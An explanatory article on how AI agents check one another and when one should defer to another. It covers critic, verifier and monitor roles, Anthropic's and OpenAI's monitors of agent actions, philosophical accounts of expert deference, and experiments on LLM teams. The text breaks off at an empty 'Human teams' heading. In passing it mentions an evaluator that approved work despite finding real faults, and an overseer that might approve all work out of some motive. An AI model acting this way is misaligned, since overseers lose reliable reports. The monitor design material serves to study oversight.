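# When AI agents check one another: deference, shared errors and collusion among critics, verifiers and monitors

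## What do critics, verifiers and monitors do, and what is deference between agents?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps, usually with tools such as a web browser, a file system or a program that runs code. At each step the model reads the history of the task, chooses an action, receives the result and adds it to the history. In a multi-agent system, several agents exchange messages or files. In many of these systems, some agents do the work and others check it. The checkers may criticise a draft, accept or reject a finished product, or watch for misconduct during the work. Workers and checkers sometimes disagree, and then one has to give way to the other.

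*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes one agent from several by the number of places where decisions are made. A model that rereads and criticises its own draft is still a single agent under this definition, because it plans, acts and criticises itself in one loop. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "agentic AI" for systems of several co-ordinated agents and "AI agent" for the single unit. Neither definition requires the agents to be different models, so two copies of one model with different instructions count as two agents, even though their underlying knowledge is the same.

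### One coding task, three agents

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described a coding system with a planner, a generator and an evaluator. The generator does the job of the "executor" in other systems, and the evaluator does the critic's job. In one run, the user asked in a single sentence for a program for making retro video games, including level and character editors and a mode for playing the games.

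The planner turned that sentence into a specification of 16 features, spread over ten rounds of work. Anthropic had told it to avoid fine technical detail, since a wrong detail at this stage would carry into all the later work. The generator then worked through the features one at a time. Before it wrote any code in a round, it had to propose to the evaluator what it would build and how to check that it worked, and the two agents exchanged files until they agreed. The agreement for the round that covered the level editor had 27 criteria.

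The generator then wrote the code, checked it and handed it over. The evaluator opened the running program in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and graded the round on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below the threshold, the round failed and the generator received a detailed list of what was wrong. Only the evaluator could overrule the other agent, but the generator had helped set the criteria beforehand.

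Other designers arrange the handovers differently. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe the system of their company, Isotopes AI. The user must approve the plan before any work begins. Planners receive the user's request and background material, executors the steps of the plan and earlier outputs, and critics the results of execution. A critic of outputs can stop an executor but cannot rewrite the plan. When a critic rejects something, the team that produced it tries again under the same plan, and the layer above gets only the approved version. If the rejections continue, the case goes to the user for replanning.

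In *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each executor receives its own subtask, instructions and whatever earlier agents produced for it, without the overall task. This keeps the work simple enough for a cheaper model, but an executor that can't see the overall task can hardly object that its subtask makes no sense as part of it.

### The oversight roles and their powers

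A checking agent's title is a poor guide to what it does. Among the well-known coding systems listed in *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the agent that supplies critical feedback is called "QA Engineer" in one, "Reviewer" in another and "Test Designer" in a third. The "critic" in *AgentForge* (2026) reads the full set of results at the end and returns PASS or FAIL, which is a verifier's job. It is safer to classify checking agents by what they examine, when they act and what they can do about the problems they find.

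| Role | What it examines | When it acts | Usual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | A proposed answer, for faults | While the answer can still change | Advises; the producer revises |
| Verifier | A finished answer, plan or piece of code | At a gate, before the work moves on | Accepts or vetoes |
| Monitor | Another agent's actions | During the work, or in review of its record | Raises an alarm; sometimes blocks or pauses |
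| Judge | The outputs of other models | Once the outputs exist | Scores or labels; votes if it sits on a panel |

Agents in the same role can have very different amounts of power. The critic in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) only gives advice, which the receiving agent may follow fully, partly or not at all. The critic in *LLM-Cave* (2025) can override a planner. The planner proposes an action, and the critic states how confident it is that the action is sound. The action goes ahead only if that confidence exceeds a threshold, set at 0.7 in the experiments; otherwise, the critic overrides the planner.

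*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) allows the verifier to be a human expert, a language model or a rule-based program, and places it between the planner and the executor so that it inspects the plan before the executor acts on it. *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (2025), a survey, describes some systems that call a code reviewer at every step and others that call it only at the end.

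A judge's score has no effect until somebody attaches a consequence to it. Anthropic's evaluator graded like a judge, and the thresholds made it a verifier. Where several judges or verifiers form a panel, the system usually follows the majority, so no single member can block an output. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues instead gave every specialised critic a veto, so one critic can stop an output even if the others find nothing wrong with it. This causes more false alarms. If five critics each wrongly reject 5% of good outputs, independently of one another, the veto rule stops about 23% of good outputs. Majority voting stops only about 0.1%, but it lets through a fault that only one of the five can recognise.

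Unlike critics and verifiers, monitors check how an agent behaves, because an agent can produce an excellent answer while doing something its user would never have allowed. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use models as monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one such monitor in a setting called auto mode, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) lists as open to all users since July 2026.

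Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which a second model checks potentially harmful commands before they run. The second model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, then decides whether the user authorised the action. It does not see the agent's explanations, because Anthropic feared that the agent could argue it into a bad decision. If the second model blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to the human. This last step is called escalation, and designers can add it to any of the four roles.

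OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents reviews the whole session rather than each step alone. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a sequence of steps can lead to an unacceptable outcome even if each step looks harmless. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. The user can let the agent continue if they decide the alarm was false, so the human's judgement overrides the monitor's.

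### Authority and expertise

The powers in the table are forms of authority, which the system's rules give to an agent, such as permission to block the output. Expertise means being the agent most likely to be right about a particular question, so the expert may be the critic on one question and the executor on the next. *LLM-Cave* shows that authority need have little to do with expertise, since its planner and critic are the same model under different instructions. The critic may still notice something the planner missed, because checking a move can be easier than finding one, but it has no deeper knowledge to justify giving it the final decision.

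The agent with authority over a decision may not be the one with the relevant expertise. During the early development of the coding system *ExecuGraph* (2026), a reviewer model with a veto confidently blocked correct code, although the coder was the expert on that question. The designers transferred the veto to an agent that runs the code against tests. These tests are fixed in advance for problems in their benchmark, but a language model writes them for all other problems. A mistaken test can reject a correct program just as a mistaken reviewer can, so the outcome for those problems still depends on a model's judgement, now that of the test writer.

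Vijayaraghavan and colleagues took the opposite approach. In their system, a critic must also approve output that passes the automated tests, using criteria that the planner declared beforehand, because they hold that tests miss errors. The two designs rest on different assumptions about which check is more often right, and the answer may well differ between a sorting function and a financial report.

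An agent can also have the authority and relevant knowledge but fail to use them. In early runs of Anthropic's coding system, the evaluator identified real faults, decided they were not serious, and approved the work anyway.

### Deference, averaging and ignoring

Deference means adopting another agent's judgement in place of one's own. The alternatives are to ignore the other agent or to average the two views. Psychologists who study how people take advice have a procedure that tells these apart, which *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes. A person makes a first judgement, then receives advice, then makes a final judgement. The measure of interest is the share of the distance between first judgement and advice that the revision covers:

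weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

Suppose an agent expects a database transfer to take 40 minutes and a second agent estimates 100. The weight on the second agent's advice is 0 if the first agent's final estimate stays at 40 (it ignored the advice), 0.5 if it moves to 70 (it averaged the two estimates), and 1 if it moves to 100 (it deferred). *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) applies this measure to people who make forecasts with advice from AI. It excludes cases where the first forecast and the advice are less than five units apart, because a trivial revision would then produce a large weight.

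Averaging agents' estimates is a serious alternative to deferring to one agent. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) describes a finance chief who has forecasts from a panel of economists and can either rely on the economist with the best recent record or average all the forecasts. In the transfer example, the two estimates are 40 and 100 minutes, so their average is 70. If the true time is 75 minutes, the average misses by only 5 and the better estimate by 25, because the errors lie on opposite sides of the truth and largely cancel. If the true time is 95, the average misses by 25 and the better estimate by 5. Deference does better than averaging only under certain conditions, chiefly that the gap in ability is large enough and there is some way to know which agent is better.

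Verdicts such as "this function is correct" have no midpoint, so agents must compromise in other ways, for instance by accepting some of a reviewer's changes and refusing the rest. The final answer alone doesn't show whether an agent gave in or agreed from the start, so experimenters also need each agent's answer from before the discussion.

Deference is also distinct from compliance. When Anthropic's evaluator marked a round as failed, the generator had to revise its work whether or not its own assessment had changed. Some systems make deference automatic, so the agents have no choice. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied a sequence of planner, executor and critic. Each later agent receives the earlier answers, and the system publishes the critic's answer whenever there is one, so in effect it defers to the critic.

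### The best member as the standard of comparison

Whoever runs a team of agents could have run its strongest member alone, for less money and in less time. Comparing the team with its average member can hide the fact that the strongest member would have scored higher. If four agents score 50, 55, 60 and 80% on a set of questions when working alone, and 70% as a team, teamwork appears to have added about nine points to their average of 61%, but the team scored ten points below its best member.

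Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, take the terms for this from research on human teams. A team with weak synergy does better than its average member, and a team with strong synergy matches or exceeds its best member. They express the shortfall as a share of the best member's score, so the shortfall in the example is 10/80, or 12.5%. The same standard applies to a worker and its checker. If a weak coder improves after a strong critic reviews its code, one still has to ask how well the critic would have done writing the code itself.

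A team could in principle beat its best member, because the agent that is strongest overall is not strongest on every question. Pappu and colleagues therefore also calculate an upper limit, the score a team would get if it chose a correct answer whenever at least one member had given one. This limit should be read with some caution on multiple-choice questions, because it includes lucky guesses. If four agents guessed independently among four options, each would score 25% on average, but the upper limit for the team would be about 68%.

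An invented example shows the two ways deference goes wrong. An executor answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. A critic then reads each answer and gives its own. It corrects 24 of the 30 wrong answers, which Barrak calls repair, and replaces 14 of the 70 right answers with wrong ones, which Barrak calls harm. If the system ignores the critic, it scores 70. If it always defers, it scores 80, which is the critic's own score. If it deferred only where the critic was right, it would score 94.

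An agent that defers too little to real expertise misses some of the 24 repairs, while one that defers too much to a mistaken agent accepts some of the 14 harms. If there had been 28 harms, always deferring would have left the system with 66, worse than having no critic at all. Making agents more willing to accept correction in general increases both repairs and harms, so they need some way to tell when a correction is right.

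In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) borrow the term "authority gradient" from aviation. It means a gap in experience, ability or rank so wide that it hinders communication and leads to errors. For example, a junior pilot may see a problem and keep quiet. The paper suggests that an AI agent directed by another agent could also keep quiet, because its training has inclined it to please and to follow instructions.

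## When is it right for one agent to defer to another?

To accept a critic's helpful corrections without also accepting its harmful ones, an agent needs some reason to think the critic is more likely to be right than it is on the question at hand. Philosophers of probability have tried to state exactly what counts as such a reason, and computer scientists have tried to build systems that act on it.

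The philosophers work with credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. In 1988 Haim Gaifman studied a rule now known as the expert principle: my credence in a claim, given that the expert's credence in it is x, should be x. Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, writes it as

C(A | E(A) = n) = n

where A is the claim, C is the credence of whoever is deferring, and E(A) is the expert's credence in A. Suppose an executor treats a security reviewer as an expert on whether a code change leaks passwords. If the executor learns that the reviewer's credence in a leak is 0.2, its own should become 0.2, whatever it was before. The principle also constrains the executor in advance. If it expects the reviewer to report either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, its credence now has to be 0.5.

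The standard example of an expert in this sense is objective chance. Someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and nothing else relevant, should be 50% confident of heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* credits the precise version of this idea to David Lewis, who named it the Principal Principle in 1980.

Deferring to an expert claim by claim differs slightly from deferring to all of the expert's credences at once. Gaifman's example has three possible situations. In situation 1 the expert divides its credence equally between 1 and 2, in situation 2 between 2 and 3, and in situation 3 between 3 and 1. Someone who finds the three equally likely can obey the expert principle for every single claim. But if they learn the expert's whole set of credences, they can work out which situation they are in, while the expert remains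 at 50%. Gallow proves that the two ways of deferring differ only in cycles like this one. Adding an irrelevant coin toss to the description of each situation is enough to destroy the example, so Gallow considers the difference negligible for philosophical purposes. But in less contrived cases too, an expert's opinions can reveal something the expert does not know.

### More evidence or better judgement

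An expert may deserve deference because it has seen more, or because it is better at working out what the evidence supports. In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall called the first kind a database-expert and the second an analyst-expert. A monitor that has read the complete log of a session is a database-expert compared with an executor that remembers only the last few steps. A strong model is an analyst-expert compared with a weak one that has read the same log, because the two differ only in judgement.

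The distinction affects what the deferring agent should adopt. If the expert has all of my evidence and more, I can simply take over its credence. If I know something it doesn't, I should take over the credence it would have after learning what I know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the rule for an analyst-expert, with chance as the expert and E as my evidence:

C(p | Ch(p | E) = x, and E) = x

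Suppose a monitor is 90% confident that an executor deleted a folder without permission, but only the executor received the user's message asking for the deletion. The executor has no reason to adopt the monitor's confidence. It should show the monitor the message and ask again. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) calls an adviser a guru if we believe what we expect she would believe given our extra evidence. If the adviser is only an equal, a "peer", Elga holds that we should give her conclusions the same weight as our own.

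Many disagreements between agents arise because the designer gave them different information. An executor that receives only its own subtask may be wrong about what the user wanted, even if it is the stronger model. Sending it the missing information may resolve the disagreement without either agent deferring. If the agents still disagree after reading the same material, which one should defer depends on which judges the material better.

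### Experts who doubt themselves

The expert principle fails when the expert is unsure of its own expertise. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts modest. Their simplest example has two possible situations, a and b. In a, the expert is 70% confident that the situation is a. In b, it is only 40% confident of this. Anyone who knows this setup and hears the expert report 70% should be certain that the situation is a, but the expert principle would require them to be only 70% confident. Nobody can satisfy Reflection, the paper's name for principles of this form, while leaving open that the expert is modest.

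An earlier repair, New Reflection, requires a person to adopt the credence that the expert would have if it learned that it was the expert. In the example, that credence is 100%, so the conflict disappears. But New Reflection also permits deference to an adviser who is reliably wrong. Suppose the expert is only 20% confident of a when a is true, and only 20% confident of b when b is true. Someone undecided between a and b satisfies New Reflection for this expert, because an expert who learned that these were the expert's opinions could also work out which is true. Yet if that person lets the expert bet a dollar for them on a or b at even odds, the expert picks the wrong side every time and they lose the dollar. If they always bet on a, they would break even on average.

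Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference through decisions. I defer to an expert if, whatever decision I face, I would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with my own. They call this condition Value and compare it to giving someone power of attorney. The expert with the reversed opinions fails this test, but a modest expert can pass it. If the expert is 90% confident of a when a is true and 80% confident of b when b is true, someone who is 50% confident of each does better by letting the expert choose, even though the expert is never certain.

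Value is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which Dorst and colleagues call Total Trust. For every quantity X and every threshold t,

my estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate of X is at least t, is at least t.

When the expert's estimate is high, mine should be high too, but the two don't have to match. This condition has to cover quantities such as costs and payoffs, because trusting the expert on every yes-or-no claim is not enough. Dorst and colleagues found a case with three possible situations, to which the person deferring gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet pays 29 in the first situation, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, so the person expects to lose 0.26 on average. The person trusts the expert on every individual claim, yet the expert would accept the bet in all three situations. An agent that is trustworthy about whether each step of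 a plan will succeed may therefore still be the wrong one to decide whether the plan is worth its risks.

Dorst and colleagues also prove that I totally trust an expert if and only if I expect its estimates to be more accurate than mine by every reasonable measure of accuracy. Expecting it to do better on one popular measure, the Brier score (the squared distance between a probability and the truth), is not enough. This is a reason to be cautious about using a single leaderboard to choose which agent to defer to.

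These results apply only when the expert supplies the probabilities and the person deferring supplies the preferences, as in the definition of Value. But when an AI agent hands a decision to another agent, it usually gets back a choice, which may reflect the other agent's own goals.

### Trusting a forecaster without copying her

Most experts are experts on only some questions. One can restrict Value and Total Trust to a topic, so that an agent would let a security reviewer decide about passwords but not about page layout. With this restriction, trusting an expert differs from copying her, even if she has no doubts about herself.

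*Local Trust*, a companion essay to the paper, illustrates the gap with a weather forecaster called Alice, who gives one of four forecasts:

| Alice's credence in rain | How often she gives this forecast | Probability of rain when she does |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Before hearing from Alice, the probability of rain is 40%. When she reports 75%, a listener who knows this table should move to 70% rather than adopt her figure. But for any bet on rain, the listener does at least as well by letting her decide as by deciding without her.

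A bet that wins 28 dollars if it rains and loses 72 if it doesn't is worth taking only if rain is more than 72% likely. Without Alice, the listener declines and gets nothing. If Alice decides, she accepts when her forecast is 100% and, mistakenly, when it is 75%, for an average gain of 1.20 dollars. If the listener decides after hearing her forecast, they accept only when it is 100% and gain about 1.87 dollars on average.

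An agent in this position does best to get the expert's opinion, correct it for known biases, and then make the decision itself. Handing the decision to the expert is second best, but it can still be sensible if the agent has no record of the expert's past errors, or if correcting for them would take more time than it saves.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Some philosophers think a listener should not weigh an authority's judgement against their own reasons at all. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's directive replaces the reasons it was meant to take into account. If two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, the arbitrator considers their arguments and decides. Anyone who then weighed the same arguments alongside the decision would count them twice. Linda Zagzebski extended this account from orders to beliefs. In her view, the fact that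 an authority believes something should replace a listener's own reasons about it if the listener is more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the matter out alone. Philosophers call this replacement preemption.

Track records give some support to preemption. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time and its adviser 90%. The agent scores 90% if it always follows the adviser, but only 80% if it overrules the adviser in a random half of their disagreements. Overruling helps only if the agent can identify the disagreements in which it is more likely than the adviser to be right, and a weak agent may be poor at that too.

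Jennifer Lackey, a critic of preemption, treats experts as advisers whose opinions should be weighed with the other evidence. She objects that people who have set aside all their own reasons have no way to recognise when an authority's claim is outrageous. Preemption also gives no guidance when two authorities contradict each other, since each opinion would have to replace everything else, including the other opinion.

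The accounts differ when an expert is plainly wrong. Suppose an accounting agent with an excellent record adds up 30 invoices, all in whole euros, and reports a total of 41,212.50. A weaker agent checking the result has proof of an error, because whole numbers add up to a whole number. Under strict preemption, it disregards this proof and accepts the total. If it weighs the evidence, it rejects the total, because the first agent's record makes mistakes rare but not impossible.

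Raz addressed cases of this sort by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones, and he also used a long addition as his example. A total can be off by thousands without anyone noticing until they redo the whole sum, while a tiny error can be obvious at a glance. One could reject an authority's clear mistakes without reopening every decision it makes. With that exception, preemption comes close to a weighing rule that gives certain knowledge a great deal of weight and rough impressions very little. The weaker agent should reject the impossible 50 cents, but it should not reject a total of 41,212 just because it had expected something nearer 30,000.

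Weighing seems the better general account because it explains both why following the expert is usually right and when to stop. Preemption is a useful approximation when the expert has already considered everything the other agent knows. *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority* (Ward, 2016) reaches a similar position about courts. It distinguishes strong and weak conceptions of epistemic authority, and argues that only the weak one is appropriate in law or other settings where people can publicly justify relying on experts. It also questions Zagzebski's analogy between authority over beliefs and authority over actions. The analogy is doubtful for agents too, since an agent can comply with a decision it still thinks is wrong.

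### One strong agent against several weaker ones

Conflicting answers can be weighed numerically. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand. One agent, which is right 90% of the time, chooses the first answer, and another, which is right 70% of the time, chooses the second. Assume for now that their errors are independent.

If the first answer is correct, the strong agent was right and the weak one wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If the second answer is correct, the strong agent was wrong and the weak one right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The odds in favour of the strong agent are therefore

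(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.3 / 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.07 ≈ 3.86

and the probability that it is right is 3.86 / (1 + 3.86), or about 0.79. The weak agent should switch to the strong agent's answer. But it should hold that answer with 79% confidence rather than 90%, because its own contrary judgement was a piece of evidence that the strong agent didn't have.

Each further independent 70% agent on the other side multiplies the odds by another 0.3/0.7:

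| Agents that disagree with the 90% agent | Odds that the 90% agent is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One 70% agent | 3.86 | 0.79 |
| Two independent 70% agents | 1.65 | 0.62 |
| Three independent 70% agents | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Three copies that always answer alike | 3.86 | 0.79 |

If three independent agents agree on an answer different from the strong agent's, the strong agent is more likely wrong than right and should defer to them. If the three are copies that always give the same answer, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability that the strong agent is right returns to 0.79. Real models usually fall between these extremes, and there is a formula for how much evidence a partly correlated panel provides.

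A designer who doesn't know whether the three weaker agents are independent or copies of one another risks much more by trusting their agreement than by ignoring it. A system that always follows the strong agent is right 90% of the time. If the weaker agents are independent, the best policy is to overrule the strong agent only when all three oppose it, which raises accuracy to just 91%. If they are copies, the same policy lowers accuracy to 70%, because they always agree with one another and so overrule the strong agent whenever they disagree with it.

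The decision to defer should rest on how reliable each agent is on the kind of question in dispute. Suppose the strong agent is right on 90% of questions overall but on only 60% of those about databases, and it disagrees about a database with another agent that is right on 70% of such questions. The odds that the strong agent is right are (0.6/0.4) × (0.3/0.7), or 0.64, which gives a probability of 0.39. It should therefore defer to the other agent, despite having the better overall record.

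The assumption of even starting odds matters too. Suppose 95% of a coder's functions are correct, and a reviewer gives the right verdict on 90% of correct functions and 90% of faulty ones. When this reviewer reports a fault, the odds of a fault are (5/95) × (90/10), or 0.47, a probability of only 32%. The report is a good reason to look again, but if the coder automatically rewrote every function the reviewer rejected, about two-thirds of those functions would have been correct already.

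The calculation also assumes that the agents report what they find. If some motive leads an overseer to approve good and bad work alike, its approval multiplies the odds by one and should not change anyone's mind, however able the overseer is.

### Learning when to hand over

An agent rarely has a table of other agents' reliability on each kind of question. In machine learning, a line of research called learning to defer tries to estimate it from data. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the name in 2018 for models that can either answer a question themselves or pass it to another decision-maker, such as a doctor or a judge. Earlier models could also decline to answer, but their designers gave declining a fixed cost, so the models declined whenever their own confidence was low. Madras and colleagues made the cost depend on how well the other decision-maker would do.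 The resulting rule is to hand over input x if

expected loss of the other on x < expected loss of the agent itself on x

If all mistakes are equally bad, an agent should defer whenever the other agent is more likely to be right, so low confidence alone is a poor signal for deference. A coding agent that is 55% sure of its answer about a rare numerical bug should keep the question if the reviewer gets only half of such bugs right. But if it is 85% sure about a database query and the reviewer is right on 95% of similar queries, it should hand the query over.

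When some mistakes do more harm than others, the agent that is wrong more often may be the better one to decide. Suppose an executor has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a deletion that would do 100 units of damage. A cautious reviewer would block the deletion, with a 40% chance that the block is unnecessary and causes a delay as harmful as 5 units of damage. The executor's expected loss is 5 units and the reviewer's is 2, so the executor should defer to the reviewer.

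Training such a system requires both the correct answer and the other decision-maker's answer for each example. In 2020 Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed adding "defer" to the list of possible answers and training the model to choose from that list. Their training objective leads to the best possible rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model.

The method has two weaknesses for teams of agents. Its estimates describe the other decision-maker as it was when the data were collected, so they may be wrong if an operator has since replaced the model behind the reviewer. The agent also decides whether to hand over the decision before it sees the other's answer, like the listener who lets Alice bet, so it loses whatever it could have gained by comparing the two answers.

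### Arguments that can be checked

An agent needs much less trust in another agent if that agent can show that its claim is right. Suppose a coder that is right 90% of the time believes a program is correct, and a critic that is right 70% of the time disagrees. On their records alone, the coder should keep its view. But if the critic supplies an input that makes the program crash, the coder can confirm this by running the program on that input. It should then change its view, even if the critic's record is terrible. Similarly, anyone who doubts that a number has a certain factor can do the division.

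An agent that checks a claim still has to trust something. The coder has to trust the program that runs the test and its own understanding of what the user wanted, since a crash may not be a fault if the specification forbids the input that caused it. A check may also be able to confirm a claim but not refute it. One crash on an allowed input proves that the program has a fault, but a thousand attempts without a crash don't prove that the program is sound, so the coder still has to judge how good the critic is at finding faults.

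An argument can be convincing without being checkable. An agent that verifies each step of a proof has its own grounds for the conclusion, but one that accepts a fluent explanation because it can't think of an objection is still relying on the other agent's competence and honesty. Anthropic had this risk in mind when it hid the coding agent's explanations from the model that checks its commands. An agent that cannot verify an argument should give it about as much weight as the other agent's conclusion alone.

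## Do teams of language models follow the member who knows most?

Designers can't always decide in advance which agent should defer to which, so some let several agents discuss a problem as equals and rely on the best-informed one to persuade the others. Pappu and colleagues tested this under favourable conditions. One member of each team had the reasoning behind the answer key, and in some runs the experimenters told everyone who that member was.

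The first set of tasks comes from research on human groups. In the Moon survival exercise, a crew that has crash-landed on the Moon has to rank 15 items by their importance for survival, and NASA's ranking is the answer key. Lost at Sea poses the same problem after a yacht fire, with a key from the US Coast Guard. In Student Body President, the team ranks four candidates. The facts that all members share point to the wrong candidate, and the team also needs facts that members hold privately to find the right one.

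A ranking's error is the sum of the distances between each item's position and its position in the key. An item that belongs in 13th place but ends up 8th adds 5. A perfect ranking scores 0, and the worst possible ranking of 15 items scores 112.

Each team consisted of four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, four of GPT-4o-mini, or two of each. Both are small models from 2024. Each agent ranked the items alone and then announced its ranking. After four rounds of discussion in random speaking order, each agent gave a final answer and the majority decided. No agent had a role or any authority over the others.

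### Finding the expert and using the expert

A team can do worse than its expert because it doesn't know who the expert is, or because it knows and still doesn't follow. Pappu and colleagues separate these failures with two differences:

identification gap = team's error with the expert unnamed − team's error with the expert named

leveraging gap = team's error with the expert named − expert's error alone

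| Task | Expert alone | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Lost at Sea | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student Body President | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

On the Moon task, naming the expert made almost no difference. The team's error exceeded the expert's by 78.7% when the expert was unnamed and by 81.8% when the expert was named. (These figures apparently average the percentages of individual runs, so they differ from the ratios of the average errors.) On Lost at Sea, the excess was 55.6% with the expert unnamed and 58.6% with the expert named. Nearly all of the shortfall on these two tasks was a leveraging gap.

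The result was different in Student Body President, where naming the expert cut the error from 6.1 to 4.6. Not knowing whom to follow therefore accounted for a little under half of the shortfall. In another version, each agent held the private facts about one candidate. When the team learned which agent knew about which candidate, its excess error fell from 66% to 17%, with a standard error of 18 points, making the team statistically indistinguishable from a single agent with all the facts.

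Discussion might also hurt a team simply by garbling information. To test this, the experimenters gave all four agents the full reasoning behind the key. These teams did about as well as a single expert (last column of the table), though the test had only three runs per mix of models. The harm therefore seems to come from mixing informed and uninformed agents.

### Meeting in the middle

In one Moon discussion, an agent wanted to move the portable heating unit up to 7th place. The expert objected that the crew would be on the light side of the Moon and that their spacesuits already regulated temperature. A third agent agreed that the expert had a point and proposed 8th place as a compromise.

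Pappu and colleagues had a Google model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, label such moves in about 30 conversations per task, all from teams that knew who the expert was. Two people checked 50 of the conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels. On the Moon task, teams whose non-experts deferred more often had a smaller gap to the expert (a correlation of −0.44). The gap was larger in teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises (0.55) or whose expert gave way more often (0.58). The correlations were stronger on Student Body President, but on Lost at Sea they were all weak and not statistically significant.

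These correlations fit the idea that compromise causes the errors, but they don't prove it. A team whose members disagree more at the start has more to compromise about and may also be more likely to end up wrong.

The gap between a team and its expert also grew as teams increased in size from two agents to four and eight. The correlation between team size and the gap ranged from 0.32 to 0.59 across the three tasks, whether or not the team knew who its expert was. Part of this growth comes from the voting rule, since an expert has half the votes in a team of two but only an eighth in a team of eight.

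Stronger instructions helped considerably. Pappu and colleagues had already instructed agents to start from the expert's complete ranking, change it only for clear reasons and avoid averaging. They then used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps versions that raise the score. The best version for the Moon task stated that copying the expert exactly was the safest strategy. The team's error fell from 23.2 to 16.8, compared with 13.6 for the expert alone. The researchers take the remaining gap as evidence that the prompt's wording is not the bottleneck, yet the new wording removed two-thirds of the team's excess error over the expert. A better objection to this remedy is that a team ordered to copy one member has no reason to hold a discussion.

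### What the headline figure measures

Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams of language models underperform by 6.3% to 41.1% "even when told who the expert is". Those percentages come from a second set of experiments, which used 100 questions from each of five standard tests: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (advanced science), SimpleQA (short facts), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions) and MATH-500 (mathematics problems). The teams combined four different models. For Humanity's Last Exam, these were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

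The shortfalls in this table are relative to the at-least-one-correct bound, the upper limit from the first section. The paper reports shortfalls for teams that did not know which member was the expert, and the last column applies the same formula to teams that did.

| Test | Best single model | Team, expert unnamed | Team, expert named | At least one correct | Shortfall, unnamed | Shortfall, named |
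|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% | 14.4% | 6.5% |
| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 24.2% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% | 20.3% | 5.1% |

The range of 6.3% to 41.1% therefore applies to teams that did not know who the expert was, compared with about 4% to 24% for teams that did.

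The bound is also very hard to reach for a team without that knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5 scored 29% alone and the other three members scored between 12.5% and 15%. The bound of 47.5% includes many questions that GPT-5 got wrong and a weaker model got right. To get those right, the team would have to notice when to overrule GPT-5 in favour of a model that is right on about one question in seven. If nothing in the discussion shows when to do so, the sensible policy is to follow GPT-5 every time.

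The teams do much better when compared with the best single model. When the expert was not named, they scored lower than that model on all five tests, but the gap was two points or less (at most two questions) on four of them, and large only on MATH-500, at 10.5 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a majority vote without discussion scored 14%, so discussion brought the team most of the way to GPT-5's level even though nobody had said that GPT-5 was the strongest.

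Teams that were told which member was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five tests. This is weaker evidence for teamwork than it seems, because the experimenters used the answer key to choose the expert for each question, naming a member who had answered correctly whenever there was one. The optimised prompt for what appears to be SimpleQA even told the team that the expert's answer was correct. No working system has this information. A team that simply copied the named member would have been right on every question that any member had answered correctly, so the result measures how well teams use excellent advice about whom to trust. They used most of this advice on SimpleQA and much less of it on Humanity's Last Exam.

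Naming the expert closed more than half the gap to the bound on GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, the only announcement was a sentence calling one agent the relative expert on the topic. Failure to identify the expert was therefore a larger part of the problem here than in the survival exercises. One plausible reason is that these questions, unlike rankings, have no middle answer to settle on. The models were also mostly newer and stronger, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the task.

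### Human teams

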